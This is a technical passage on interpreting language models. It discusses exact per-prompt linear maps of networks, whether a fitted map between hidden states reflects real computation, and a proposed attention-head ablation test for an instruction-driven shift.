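For any single input, an exact linear map can describe almost everything a language model does. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, shows how to compute this map. Many of the nonlinear steps in a network have the form a(x)·x, where the multiplier a(x) depends on the input. For instance, the function x·sigmoid(x) multiplies 1 by 0.731 and 2 by 0.881. Freezing every multiplier at its value for a particular prompt makes the whole network linear. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, Golden's frozen networks reproduced the final state with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

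This doesn't make the model linear in any useful sense. Golden has to recompute the map for each prompt, and it isn't accurate even for slightly different inputs. The map is exact because it can depend on the prompt, which the claim about prompt transformations rules out. Xiong's identity is also exact for each input because it uses that input's own A and v. The informative result was that the averages also worked on new inputs.

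A good fit with one map f for all prompts is stronger evidence, but the map still isn't a step in the model's computation. A researcher finds f by relating last-token states from two separate runs, such as one on "List some facts about Lionel Messi." and one on the same request with "Answer in French." added. In the second run, the model never computes the first run's last-token state and then applies f to it. Relation decoding is different because the subject's state and the object's state belong to the same run, and the subject's state influences the object's.

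Quite different mechanisms can also produce the same f. If an instruction always replaces the same filler throughout a collection, a constant share of attention and a system of roles and fillers might both look like a translation by a fixed vector, with a small error. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the direction that best fits the states can differ from the one that matters for the output.

A more direct test would use the mechanism to predict the fit. One could read A and v for each head from a few prompts with "answer in French", use them to predict the last-token states of new prompts, and compare the predictions with the true states. One could then stop chosen heads from attending to the instruction and check whether the shared part of the shift disappears and the answer returns to English. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*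 (2026) describes a way to choose the heads by finding those whose output on a task deviates from their average behaviour, which takes one run per prompt and no contrasting prompts. If blocking a few such heads removed the shift for every topic, the linear map would have a known cause in the network.
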